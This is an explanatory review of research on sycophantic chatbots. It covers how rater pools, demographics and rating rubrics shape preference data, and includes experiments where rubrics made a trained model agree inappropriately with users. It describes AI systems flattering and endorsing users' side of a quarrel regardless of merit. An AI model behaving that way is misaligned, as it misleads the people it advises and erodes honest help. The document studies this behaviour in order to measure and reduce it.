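*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online comments about ChatGPT, describes users who compared its answers with other sources and one who pretended to be somebody else to see whether the answer changed. The woman could test the model this way by telling the story as if she were her boyfriend, but a rater who sees only her message and two finished replies cannot.

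People who know that a chatbot flatters may still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and find it less objective. It did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship, and they felt just as understood. A longer warning, which added that such agreement can harm relationships, also lowered ratings of the replies' quality by 0.14 standard deviations. Warnings might affect how raters score a flattering reply even if they do not protect users from it. All participants used the same flattering chatbot,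 so the experiment can't show whether a warning would make a rater choose B over A.

### Why people rate AI empathy highly

People like supportive replies from AI even in studies that don't compare endorsement with criticism. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review in which all 19 comparisons of perceived empathy favoured AI over human writers. In their first study, three language models and people with a psychology background answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Other participants gave the models' replies average empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. No model's replies were longer on average than the human replies, so length does not explain the difference.

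The researchers suggest that the models have learned a popular formula. They broke each reply down into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, restating what the person said, giving advice or sharing personal experience. A typical AI reply starts by restating the problem and validating the user's feelings, perhaps with some sympathy or encouragement, then turns to advice and information, with more reassurance in between.

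The full version of this template matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 40% of the human replies. In a second study, it matched 60 to 83% of replies from newer models and only 6% of popular Reddit comments. People on Reddit often described similar experiences of their own, which the models in the first study never did.

The template is a plausible explanation for the high ratings, but Gueorguieva and colleagues did not remove parts of it to see whether ratings fell. The template also doesn't require a reply to take sides. Both A and B could follow it, since B also begins with the woman's worry before turning to the breach of trust. The popularity of AI empathy is therefore better evidence that people like validation than that they like endorsement.

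Some common phrases can come across as either validation or agreement. One of the researchers' examples of validation is "You're not overreacting." If the woman is upset about weeks of distance, it means that her feelings make sense. If she has just asked whether her boyfriend's anger is unfair, it may sound like taking her side in the quarrel. A rater who rewards such phrases for their kindness may unintentionally reward agreement too.

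### When liking validation is reasonable

A distressed person may have good reason to prefer a reply that validates them. People often want comfort before an assessment, and someone who feels attacked may stop listening to advice. If a rater prefers validation for these reasons, developers should not treat the preference as an error.

Research on harassment gives this objection some support. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, showed 431 people a case of verbal harassment online and supportive replies from GPT-4o, lay people and mental health professionals. Participants found GPT-4o's replies more emotionally validating, rating them 5.25 on average, compared with 4.38 for the lay people's replies and 4.07 for the professionals'. The AI replies also made them feel more heard and better able to cope.

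Validation may not fully explain the result, because the language models also suggested more than four times as many ways of coping as human writers did. The person asking for help in these cases was the victim of abuse, so a reply that blamed the harasser was correct. Chi and colleagues likewise accept that endorsement can be appropriate when somebody has treated the user unfairly.

The objection is less convincing for Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical conflicts, in which participants took the role of a person the forum had blamed. Some participants read a critical reply in the tone of a close friend, and others read an endorsing reply in a machine-like tone. Endorsement affected their ratings of quality, how right they felt and their willingness to repair the relationship. The friendly tone had no significant effect on any of these, so a preference for kindness alone would not explain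 the results.

Some of these participants may have been right to prefer the endorsing reply. The forum's verdict is a majority opinion, and people can reasonably disagree with it. In the live chats, no independent person judged who was at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Someone who did nothing wrong has little to apologise for, so a drop in willingness to repair isn't always a harm.

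Chi and colleagues' results suggest that a reply can be both comforting and critical. Of the three kinds of reply, the therapists' were the most soothing and the least endorsing, and lay raters found them about as helpful as the others. A developer could therefore try to reduce endorsement while keeping emotional validation, and might lose little approval. Bergner and colleagues' findings don't count against this, because they concern the benefits of feeling heard, not of being told one was right in a quarrel.

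### Study participants and production raters

Nearly all the participants in these experiments came from online panels and were not raters whose choices trained a chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' studies, participants spent 12 to 20 minutes on a survey and rated one reply or conversation. They had no guide to good advice, no reviewer checking their work and no risk of losing a contract. Raters who help train chatbots may judge hundreds of replies under rules about flattery, preaching and warmth.

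Practice could help production raters recognise stock phrases and hidden agreement, though time pressure could make both harder to spot. Contractors on projects such as OpenAI's Project Lily are also observers, so agreement may appeal to them less than it did to the participants who discussed their own conflicts.

Ordinary users who click on the answer they prefer are closer to those participants, because the quarrel is their own. They may be even more attached to their side of the story, since the live chats were about past conflicts chosen to be relatively minor, whereas the woman is asking while her boyfriend is still furious.

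## Differences between groups of raters

Many of the experiments on validation recruited only Americans, and their main results are averages, which can hide groups that want different advice. In the invented rater pool, 70% of the raters pick reply A seven times in ten, and the other 30% pick it four times in ten. If the larger group were all under 40 and the smaller group all over 60, a company could change its chatbot's advice by hiring older raters. If the proportions of the two groups were the same at every age and in every country, recruiting by age or country would not change the advice.

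### Two datasets that record who the raters are

Most preference datasets contain little or no information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online panel Prolific. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each and roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas to get similar numbers from each region. Everyone spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

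Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, about something that mattered to them, such as family or religion, or about something controversial. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to score up to four replies to their opening message. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

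This design separates stated preferences, which people report in a survey, from those they show when judging actual replies. Kirk and colleagues call the second kind contextual, because economists use "revealed preference" in a stricter sense. The two were only weakly correlated. Someone who says in a survey that an AI should be honest may still give a less honest reply the higher score after a quarrel at home. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the task may have weakened the link.

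*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds are in languages other than English. Raters chose the best of four replies and were told to rely solely on their own opinion, ignoring what the company or other people might value.

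The dataset's main innovation is how the researchers produced the replies. Developers usually sample each candidate reply independently, and the candidates are often much alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can't show this preference by choosing among them.

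They therefore asked one model to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values". This is negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They tested it on everyday prompts using two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, which stress religion, parent-child ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A set of four replies included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time with ordinary sampling and 60% of the time with the new method.

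This matters for advice about family duty. Neither A nor B suggests that the woman ask an older relative to mediate, or mentions what a couple owes their families. A rater who would have preferred a reply that did so has to choose between A and B anyway, and that choice looks the same in the data as any other rater's.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that models can't learn a preference from replies that don't express it. They had an AI judge pick the more traditional reply in every comparison and trained two Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained models gave a more traditional answer than the untrained models 56% and 53% of the time. With the varied replies, both figures rose to between 81% and 82%. A dataset with too little variety in its replies can therefore make groups of raters look more alike than they are.

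### Countries, politics and other divisions

To compare countries directly, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, some asking for personal advice, such as "Help me talk to my mom." For each prompt, they chose among a standard Llama reply and three others that the researchers selected to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position.

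Preferences varied widely within each country, but their distribution looked much the same in all five. The two value scales explain much of the variation between countries in answers to the World Values Survey, but they did not explain variation between countries here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts are less political than the original survey questions, which cover subjects such as abortion and national pride.

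Countries did differ in how often participants chose the standard Llama reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the standard reply usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so that side had two options. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes most of the American choices and only about a third of the Indian ones. Indian participants may have liked the standard reply's values less, or only its style.

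The survey also does not settle the question of family duty. Some of its prompts, at most 30%, had replies that differed in their views of gender roles and marriage, or in how much they put the group before the individual. The comparison of countries covers only the other two scales. Participants also judged the replies as observers rather than as the people asking for advice.

Community Alignment can't easily fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues used a model to generate the prompts that many raters shared, and told it to avoid mental and emotional health. Raters could bring up relationships in their own messages, but then each rater judged replies to a different situation. If Brazilian raters chose gentler replies than French raters, the reason could be their preferences or the problems they wrote about.

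PRISM has the same difficulty. One of its 22 main topics is managing relationships, but participants wrote their own opening messages. After allowing for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between people's identity and their choice of topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Some participants did send near-identical messages, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. People who sent near-identical messages still disagreed about the replies.

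PRISM mainly compares groups by how they rank models, not by which kinds of advice they prefer. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, one Google model fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, and the samples from most regions covered only a few countries, so these shifts may not reflect real regional differences. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation, with one model doing well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, and another doing the reverse.

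*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found little difference between demographic groups in the behaviour they approve of. Ten people judged each scenario by choosing the better of two actions, one of which displayed a particular trait. Across about 23,000 judgements, every group in the data chose the trait-displaying action at similar rates. Choosing between actions is closer to choosing advice than ranking models is, but groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios.

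Age, politics and ethnicity may also matter in combination. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) looked at how often British and American raters called two replies a tie. In the United States, age and politics had largely separate effects, with an interaction of 7.0%. In the United Kingdom the interaction was 35.2%, so the effect of age depended much more on a person's politics. Politics and ethnicity interacted substantially in both countries. A pool with the right numbers of older people and conservatives could still have too few older conservatives. If developers discard ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a group that calls more ties has less influence on the reward model.

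### Who finds a supportive reply empathetic

The most direct evidence on emotional conversations comes from *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 116 Americans rated the empathy of replies to invented messages from people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), on a scale from 1 to 5. The messages, which a clinical psychologist had reviewed, covered panic attacks, grief, depression, abuse, social anxiety and substance use. Most of the replies came from small language models, and some from Claude Sonnet 3.5.

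People over 60 rated two of the nine models significantly higher than younger people did. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.66 among older raters and 3.51 among younger ones, and Phi 3.5 Mini averaged 3.66 and 3.48. Men and women gave nearly identical ratings to every model. Participants who were not white gave somewhat higher ratings than white participants, but these differences were not statistically significant.

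The next table gives the differences in standard deviations. The last column converts these figures into the largest share of the variation in ratings that each division of raters could explain.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Share of variation explained, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and younger, Llama 3.2 3B | +0.16 | 0.6% |
| Graduate education and less, Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.26 | 1.7% |
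| Graduate education and less, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −0.20 | 1.0% |
| Men and women, all models | under 0.05 either way | under 0.1% |

Even these small differences are less certain than the significance tests make them appear. For the age difference, the reported test result and effect size are consistent only if the researchers counted more than a thousand ratings as though each came from a different person. A few people over 60 who each gave high ratings to many replies could have produced much of the gap.

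BN and colleagues conclude that older adults value validation before solutions, citing replies that told the person there was nothing to be embarrassed about and then offered a simple way to cope. This is plausible, but the models also differed in clarity and relevance, and some low-scoring replies contained phrases that made little sense. Older raters may just have cared more about plain language.

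A higher score also doesn't necessarily change a preference dataset. If people over 60 gave both A and B an extra 0.15 points, they would still choose between them as younger people do. Older raters in the study don't seem to have been more generous across the board, because only two of the nine models got a clear boost from them. But the participants were rating empathy, and both A and B are sympathetic, so the study doesn't show whether older people are more likely to side with the boyfriend.

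Education produced the largest differences in the table and is one of the harder traits to balance in a rater pool. Zhang and colleagues tried to match it in Community Alignment but gave up. Their balanced American group matches the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but 41% of its members had at least some graduate education and only 9% had no more than secondary schooling. The labelers for InstructGPT were mostly graduates too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models' opinions with a large European survey, found that the models better matched the views of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The survey was not about advice, and the match could come from the text models learn from rather than from raters.

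Older people are also hard to recruit. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with Community Alignment's software that the organisers helped them by live video call. Only 46 of the 1,095 participants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) were over 60. If older people do want different advice, a typical dataset will contain few choices that show it.

### Why a small share of variance can still matter

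It would be wrong to conclude from figures like 0.6% that the make-up of a pool is irrelevant. Suppose the two kinds of rater in the invented pool are equally common. They differ by 30 percentage points in how often they pick A, which is a very large gap. The share of the variation in individual choices that comes from the difference between the groups is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3²) / (0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 9%

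When A gets 55% of all choices, differences between the groups account for 9% of the total variation. The other 91% comes from variation within the groups, since even raters who lean towards agreement pick B three times in ten. Knowing a rater's group would therefore help little in predicting one choice, but changing the mix of groups would clearly change A's overall share.

The differences in the PTSD study are much smaller. Suppose that younger raters are evenly split between A and B, and that older raters' preference for A over B is 0.16 standard deviations stronger. The older raters would then pick A about 56% of the time. If a company increased the proportion of older raters from 5% to 25%, A's share of all judgements would rise from 50.3% to 51.6%. With β = 1, hardly anyone would notice the change. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would give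 A 65% of the time instead of 53%. A small demographic difference can therefore matter if the pool is almost evenly divided and training pressure is strong.

### Groups and individuals

Some apparent differences between groups may be differences between a few individuals. If a dataset has only one Brazilian man over 60, a model that learns to predict "older Brazilian men" has learned that one man's rating habits. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which studied how people judge texts on subjects other than advice, found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their judgements. It also points out that some studies report that demographic information improves predictions without checking whether knowing which person gave each rating would improve them as much.

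Tailoring a model to each person's ratings helps, but so far only slightly more than training it on everyone's. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back about two years after the original study, and 530 took part. The researchers had trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings, and another that also learned a profile of each person from that person's ratings. Participants talked to both versions and to the ordinary model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the individual version 5.8 points above it, so training on everyone's ratings provided about three quarters of the improvement.

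One of the experiment's four subjects was emotional wellbeing, which had not been among the original conversation types. The advantage of the trained versions was no different there. This suggests that people from many countries like many of the same things in emotional conversations, at least when they judge a chatbot right after talking to it. The result is weaker evidence about quarrels, because people can all like detailed, friendly replies and still disagree about who should apologise.

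The individual version may also have had too little data to learn from, since the median participant in PRISM made only 19 comparisons. No version learned only from a narrow group, such as American men, so the experiment can't show how much the diversity of the pool contributed.

Some participants talked to a model that had only a demographic description of them, with details such as their age, gender and employment status. They gave it an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the version that had learned from their ratings. Much of the reason for the lower ratings of models with written descriptions was that their replies were shorter.

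The researchers also had GPT-4o play the role of each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes for AI behaviour. After reading the participant's four conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Some of the variation within groups therefore comes from individuals' own inconsistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues also found in the original PRISM data.

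### A different pool still gives one average

Recruiting differently can nevertheless correct a pool that over-represents one kind of rater. If the two kinds in the invented pool are equally common among users, the pool should contain them in equal numbers too. A's share of the judgements then falls from 61% to

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

and the reward gap falls from about 0.45 to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 55% of the time instead of 61%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 88% of the time instead of 99%.

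Although the new pool represents the users accurately, the chatbot with β = 0.1 still favours A more than either half of the users does. Better recruitment has changed the average, but the chatbot still applies one average to everyone.

Kirk and colleagues found a comparable limit in the real PRISM data. They simulated panels of raters that each chose one chatbot for everyone, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Larger panels usually chose better. Panels of only American men tended to choose chatbots that suited other Americans less well. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not white.

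No panel could have satisfied everyone, because participants disagreed about which model was best. Even the most popular model got the top score at most 45% of the time when it was among the four that an American participant saw.

Broader recruitment may partly explain why Community Alignment shows a smaller preference for agreeable replies. But Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreement they measured in their survey was within countries, which suggests that recruiting in more countries may diversify a pool less than expected. A company that wants raters who would choose B may do better to have candidates judge sample quarrels than to ask where they live.

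## Experiments that change the rating instructions

A company can rewrite its instructions much faster than it can recruit different raters. Randomly giving raters different instructions for the same pairs of replies is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a rewrite, because any difference in their choices then comes from the instructions. No one appears to have published such an experiment on relationship advice. The existing experiments use hate speech, a simple computer game, or AI judges (language models that score replies in place of people).

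### Asking for an opinion or setting a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims for annotation instructions. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the data show how opinions vary. In prescriptive annotation, all raters apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. For the quarrel over the text messages, raters doing a descriptive task would choose the reply they personally prefer. In a prescriptive task, they would choose the reply that better meets given criteria, such as whether it considers the boyfriend's side.

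Anthropic's 2022 project was closer to the descriptive approach, while OpenAI's more detailed guide was closer to the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate but warn that people who build datasets often choose neither. The resulting data then don't accurately reflect either raters' opinions or any single rule.

To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the table, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

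| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

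The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition to work from, and its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. The detailed guidelines were therefore what raised agreement in the prescriptive group. The one sentence about difficult personal situations in Anthropic's 2022 guide looks more like the short definition than the detailed guidelines.

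The experiment may overstate how much guidelines usually help, because the researchers used only posts that three earlier raters had disagreed about. Hate speech is also easier to define than good advice. A guideline can list the protected groups, but good advice may depend on facts the guideline can't include, such as what a couple had agreed about privacy. Röttger and colleagues accept that even extensive guidelines leave gaps, which raters must fill with their own judgement.

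High agreement among raters also makes the choice of rule more important. If detailed criteria led 94% of the invented rater pool to the same reply, instead of 61%, the reward gap would grow from 0.45 to 2.75. Even under mild training pressure (β = 1), the chatbot would give that reply 94% of the time. This would be an improvement if the criteria favoured the better advice, but a crude ban on preaching would lead nearly all raters to make the same mistake.

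### Teaching raters a standard

People can also learn a standard through practice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments in which participants compared two short paths of a vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved through a game. Raters can compare the paths by adding up the points each has earned or by judging how far each departs from the best possible moves. The second method is harder because raters have to think about what could happen next.

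In one experiment, researchers taught some participants to count points and others to judge the quality of the moves, using a worked example and feedback on practice comparisons. A control group learned the game but neither standard. Each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs. Both kinds of training significantly shifted participants' choices towards the standard they had learned.

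The effect carried over only partly when participants learned a standard in one game and then judged paths in another. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but among those who had learned to judge the moves, choices fit that standard no better than the control group's did. They also reported more trouble focusing and following the standard, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some standards and settings but not others.

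The game is very different from a quarrel between partners, so the pattern may not hold for advice. If it does, raters who have worked through practice examples will find it easier to apply a simple rule to new conversations (penalise a lecturing tone) than a demanding one (work out which reply would help the woman more a month later).

Raters who follow their training don't necessarily produce better data. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the raters' choices to train a reward function, people taught to judge the moves provided more useful data than the control group. People taught to count points also followed their training, but their choices gave comparatively poor results.

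In another experiment, the researchers displayed a number next to each path, either its points or a measure of how far it departed from the best moves. They didn't tell participants to use it, but participants' choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw. The information on a rating screen can therefore influence raters' choices, as instructions do.

### Detailed rubrics for advice

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, provide the best evidence that lay raters can apply a detailed rubric to advice. They studied replies that offer comfort instead of the help a user asked for, in nine areas including relationships and parenting. Their rubric uses a deletion test, in which raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply.

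Two people recruited online scored 191 replies after reading definitions of each score and worked examples and taking a comprehension check. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.79 for how far comfort had displaced help and 0.89 for how well a reply advanced the user's goal. Their average displacement scores agreed well with the researchers' own, at 0.82. No raters worked without the rubric, so the study can't show how much of this agreement came from the guidance.

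The rubric depends on what the user wants. If someone asks only for comfort, raters mark a reply down for unsolicited problem-solving, so warmth doesn't count as a fault. But the rubric wouldn't reliably separate A from B. Even without its sympathetic sentences, A says that the boyfriend is overreacting to a problem he caused, which a rater could accept as a complete answer to the woman's question. In one part of the study, 35.0% of replies were sycophantic, but only 7.5% offered comfort in place of help.

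Rubrics have worked less well for endorsement itself. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study caught only 60% of the confirmed endorsement, even though they were using a simplified version of the trained raters' rubric. They correctly identified whether a reply came from the friend, the therapist or the ordinary model 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Training and practice may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Ariel and Laban's raters scored 191 replies each, while Chi and colleagues' participants scored three. The tasks also differ, and it is probably easier to judge what remains of a reply without its comforting sentences than to decide whether a sentence such as "you deserved an explanation" comforts the user or takes their side.

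*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric that addresses agreement more directly. Its test has 420 pairs of replies, with some prompts taken from AmITheAsshole. In each pair, one reply reasons about the user's problem and the other flatters or agrees with the user. Annotators first studied examples of both kinds and got feedback on practice tasks. They then chose the reply with the stronger reasoning and scored both replies from 1 to 5 for critical thinking and, separately, for fluency. Under the guidelines, they could not choose a reply for its politeness or polish alone.

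In one example, a manager wants to give a poorly performing colleague a positive review because the colleague is going through a divorce. Reply A praises the manager's empathy and supports the plan. It scores 2 for critical thinking and 5 for fluency. Reply B recommends giving honest feedback and offering support separately, and it scores 5 and 4. A rater who followed this rubric would almost certainly choose B, because it gives a reason for its verdict and challenges the manager's assumption.

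Beacon doesn't show that the rubric changed raters' choices, because no other group judged the same pairs under different instructions. The researchers also designed each pair to contain one principled and one sycophantic reply, so the choice may have been fairly obvious. The rubric's lowest critical thinking score is for "uncritical agreement", which could lead raters to mark down a short reply that supports a user who is right.

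### Training a model with opposite rubrics

Researchers can control an AI judge's instructions exactly and repeat them for every reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to test whether rubrics based on values that seem good make a chatbot agree with users inappropriately.

The researchers started with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to cause sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight, and 2,072 values scored at least 3 out of 5. The researchers took 200 of these, favouring common values with high scores. For each one, the model predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic and an appropriate reply. For 90 values, it predicted the sycophantic reply at least 85% of the time. The researchers chose 20 distinct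 values from the top 50.

Each of the 20 values then got two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it by rewarding its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics that emphasised the values from a request that didn't mention sycophancy. The table summarises four pairs and gives the difference each made to the trained model's rate of inappropriate agreement.

| Value | The emphasised rubric favours | The suppressed rubric favours | Difference, in percentage points |
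|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views without raising doubts | Challenging the user's position when warranted | +6.0 |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account and framing | Questioning the account and offering other perspectives | +4.7 |
| Social harmony | Avoiding corrections, even of factual errors | Correcting errors, even if this causes friction | +4.0 |
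| User compliance | Agreeing with the user and never pushing back | Independent judgement and pushback | +3.7 |

All four emphasised rubrics favour reply A, and their opposites favour B. The narrative-integrity rubric is especially relevant to quarrels because it penalises any reply that questions the user's side of the story.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with each of the 40 rubrics, and another with a neutral one. At each step, the model wrote eight replies to a message from HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 5 under the rubric. Training then made a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

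advantage = (reward of this reply − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

This formula can give a slight preference the same effect as a strong one. Suppose that four of the eight replies resemble A and four resemble B. If the judge gives the A-like replies a 5 and the B-like replies a 1, their advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 4 and 3 produce the same advantages. A rubric that slightly but consistently favours endorsement can therefore change the model as much as one that strongly favours it, at least when no other difference between the replies affects their scores.

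After 1,000 training steps, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested every model on the same 3,328 messages. Models trained with emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with suppressed rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. The neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so about two thirds of the gap came from emphasising the values and one third from suppressing them. The difference had the expected sign for all 20 values, which would happen about once in a million times if each sign were a coin toss. The gap was still growing when training ended, having risen from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

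### How much the rubric experiment shows

The researchers searched for values that would cause trouble, so the average gap isn't an estimate of an ordinary rubric's effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations, reduced it. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because each rubric had only one training run and, with this many test messages, the margin of error for a single pair of rubrics is about 2 points either way.

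The models learned to agree, as expected, since many of the emphasised rubrics almost explicitly instructed the judge to reward agreement. More surprisingly, these strongly opposed instructions produced a gap of only 3 points. Under the neutral rubric, the model already agreed inappropriately in more than a third of its replies. The small gap may be due to the model's size or the short training, and a larger model could respond more or less strongly. Only about a fifth of the test messages concerned moral judgements, and the researchers don't report the rubrics' effects on these separately.

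The rubric that emphasised empathy asked for replies that validate the user's feelings and make them feel heard, but it didn't tell the judge to reward agreement with the user's opinions. The rubric that suppressed empathy put factual accuracy first. The model trained with it still agreed inappropriately slightly more often than the model trained with the neutral rubric, which didn't happen with any other suppressed rubric. The difference could easily be noise, but it fits the evidence that comfort and endorsement are separate, and that discouraging comfort is a poor way to reduce endorsement.

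### Instructions that overcorrect

Warning a language model judge against flattery can make its choices worse. Pandey and colleagues gave language models the same rubric as their human annotators and asked them to choose between the replies in 75 of Beacon's pairs. Several models matched the human choice more than 90% of the time. They then added a warning for each model based on its mistakes.

Most models did worse with the warning. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 93% to 61%, or from 70 correct choices to 46. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88% to 79%. GPT-4o stayed at 93%, and Mixtral 8×7B got one more pair right.

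The warning for Gemma may explain its fall. Gemma had tended to choose evasive replies, so the warning included instructions to reward confidence and penalise phrases such as "it depends" and "consider both sides". But a sycophantic reply can be very confident. In the running example, A blames the boyfriend without hesitation, while B recognises both the woman's worry and his reason to be angry. Pandey and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are unreliable against sycophancy, but the experiment may also show that these particular prompts failed to distinguish balance from evasion.

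More detailed guidance doesn't reliably improve general performance either. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, tested several sets of instructions for an AI judge and trained a model on the judgements from each. When the judge compared replies in pairs, the trained models averaged between 40.7 and 41.9 on five general benchmarks, whether or not the judge had guidelines or had to explain its choice. The best average, 42.7, came from plain instructions to score one reply at a time. These benchmarks don't measure endorsement, so a rubric could change a chatbot's personal advice without changing its benchmark scores.

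### From AI judges to people

People may respond differently from AI judges to the same instructions. An AI judge is given the rubric with every reply it rates, while a human rater may read the guide once and then work from memory. Röttger and colleagues note that raters need enough time for each item to look things up. On a hurried project, raters may later rely on the rules they remember most easily.

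People also interpret instructions in different ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that raters have considerable discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and honesty. One AI judge is likely to apply much the same reading to thousands of replies, so a badly worded rubric biases all its scores in the same direction. In a human pool, the effects of different readings may partly cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because they understand a criterion differently, developers should fix the question instead of treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

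The format of the question can change which reply a rater favors. Ghafouri and colleagues describe classic experiments in which people chose one option in a direct comparison but gave the other a higher score. A rater could likewise pick reply A over reply B when the two appear side by side, but score B higher when judging each alone.

AI judges may be better than lay raters at recognising endorsement. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI judges using the full rubric agreed with the average of the two clinically trained raters at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average of the lay raters. A rule against endorsement might work with an AI judge but fail with untrained people. AI judges don't have this advantage on every question, though. Ariel and Laban's two lay raters agreed much more with the researchers (0.82) than with two AI judges (0.49) on how far comfort had displaced help.

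Raters may also disregard instructions they disagree with, or set aside their own preferences unasked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements because they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes to teach it norms they thought it should follow. A rater who would enjoy receiving A might still choose B because they think chatbots should be honest about breaches of trust. If so, telling raters what their choices are for could change the data even if the definition of a good reply stays the same.

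If only some raters follow an instruction, its effect will be weaker but may still be large enough to matter. Suppose 51% of a pool's judgements favour answer A, and new guidance makes the raters who follow it 20 percentage points more likely to choose A. If half of them follow it, A's share still rises to 61%, which is enough for a chatbot strongly optimised on those judgements to give A almost every time.

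## How much trained models owe to raters

Changing raters' choices may have little effect on a chatbot's advice, because the chatbot also learns from ordinary text and example replies. It may already side with users before preference training begins. Researchers can check this when a developer publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, but most developers don't publish them.

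*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three families of small models with published checkpoints: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. It concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training.

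### Agreement at each stage of training

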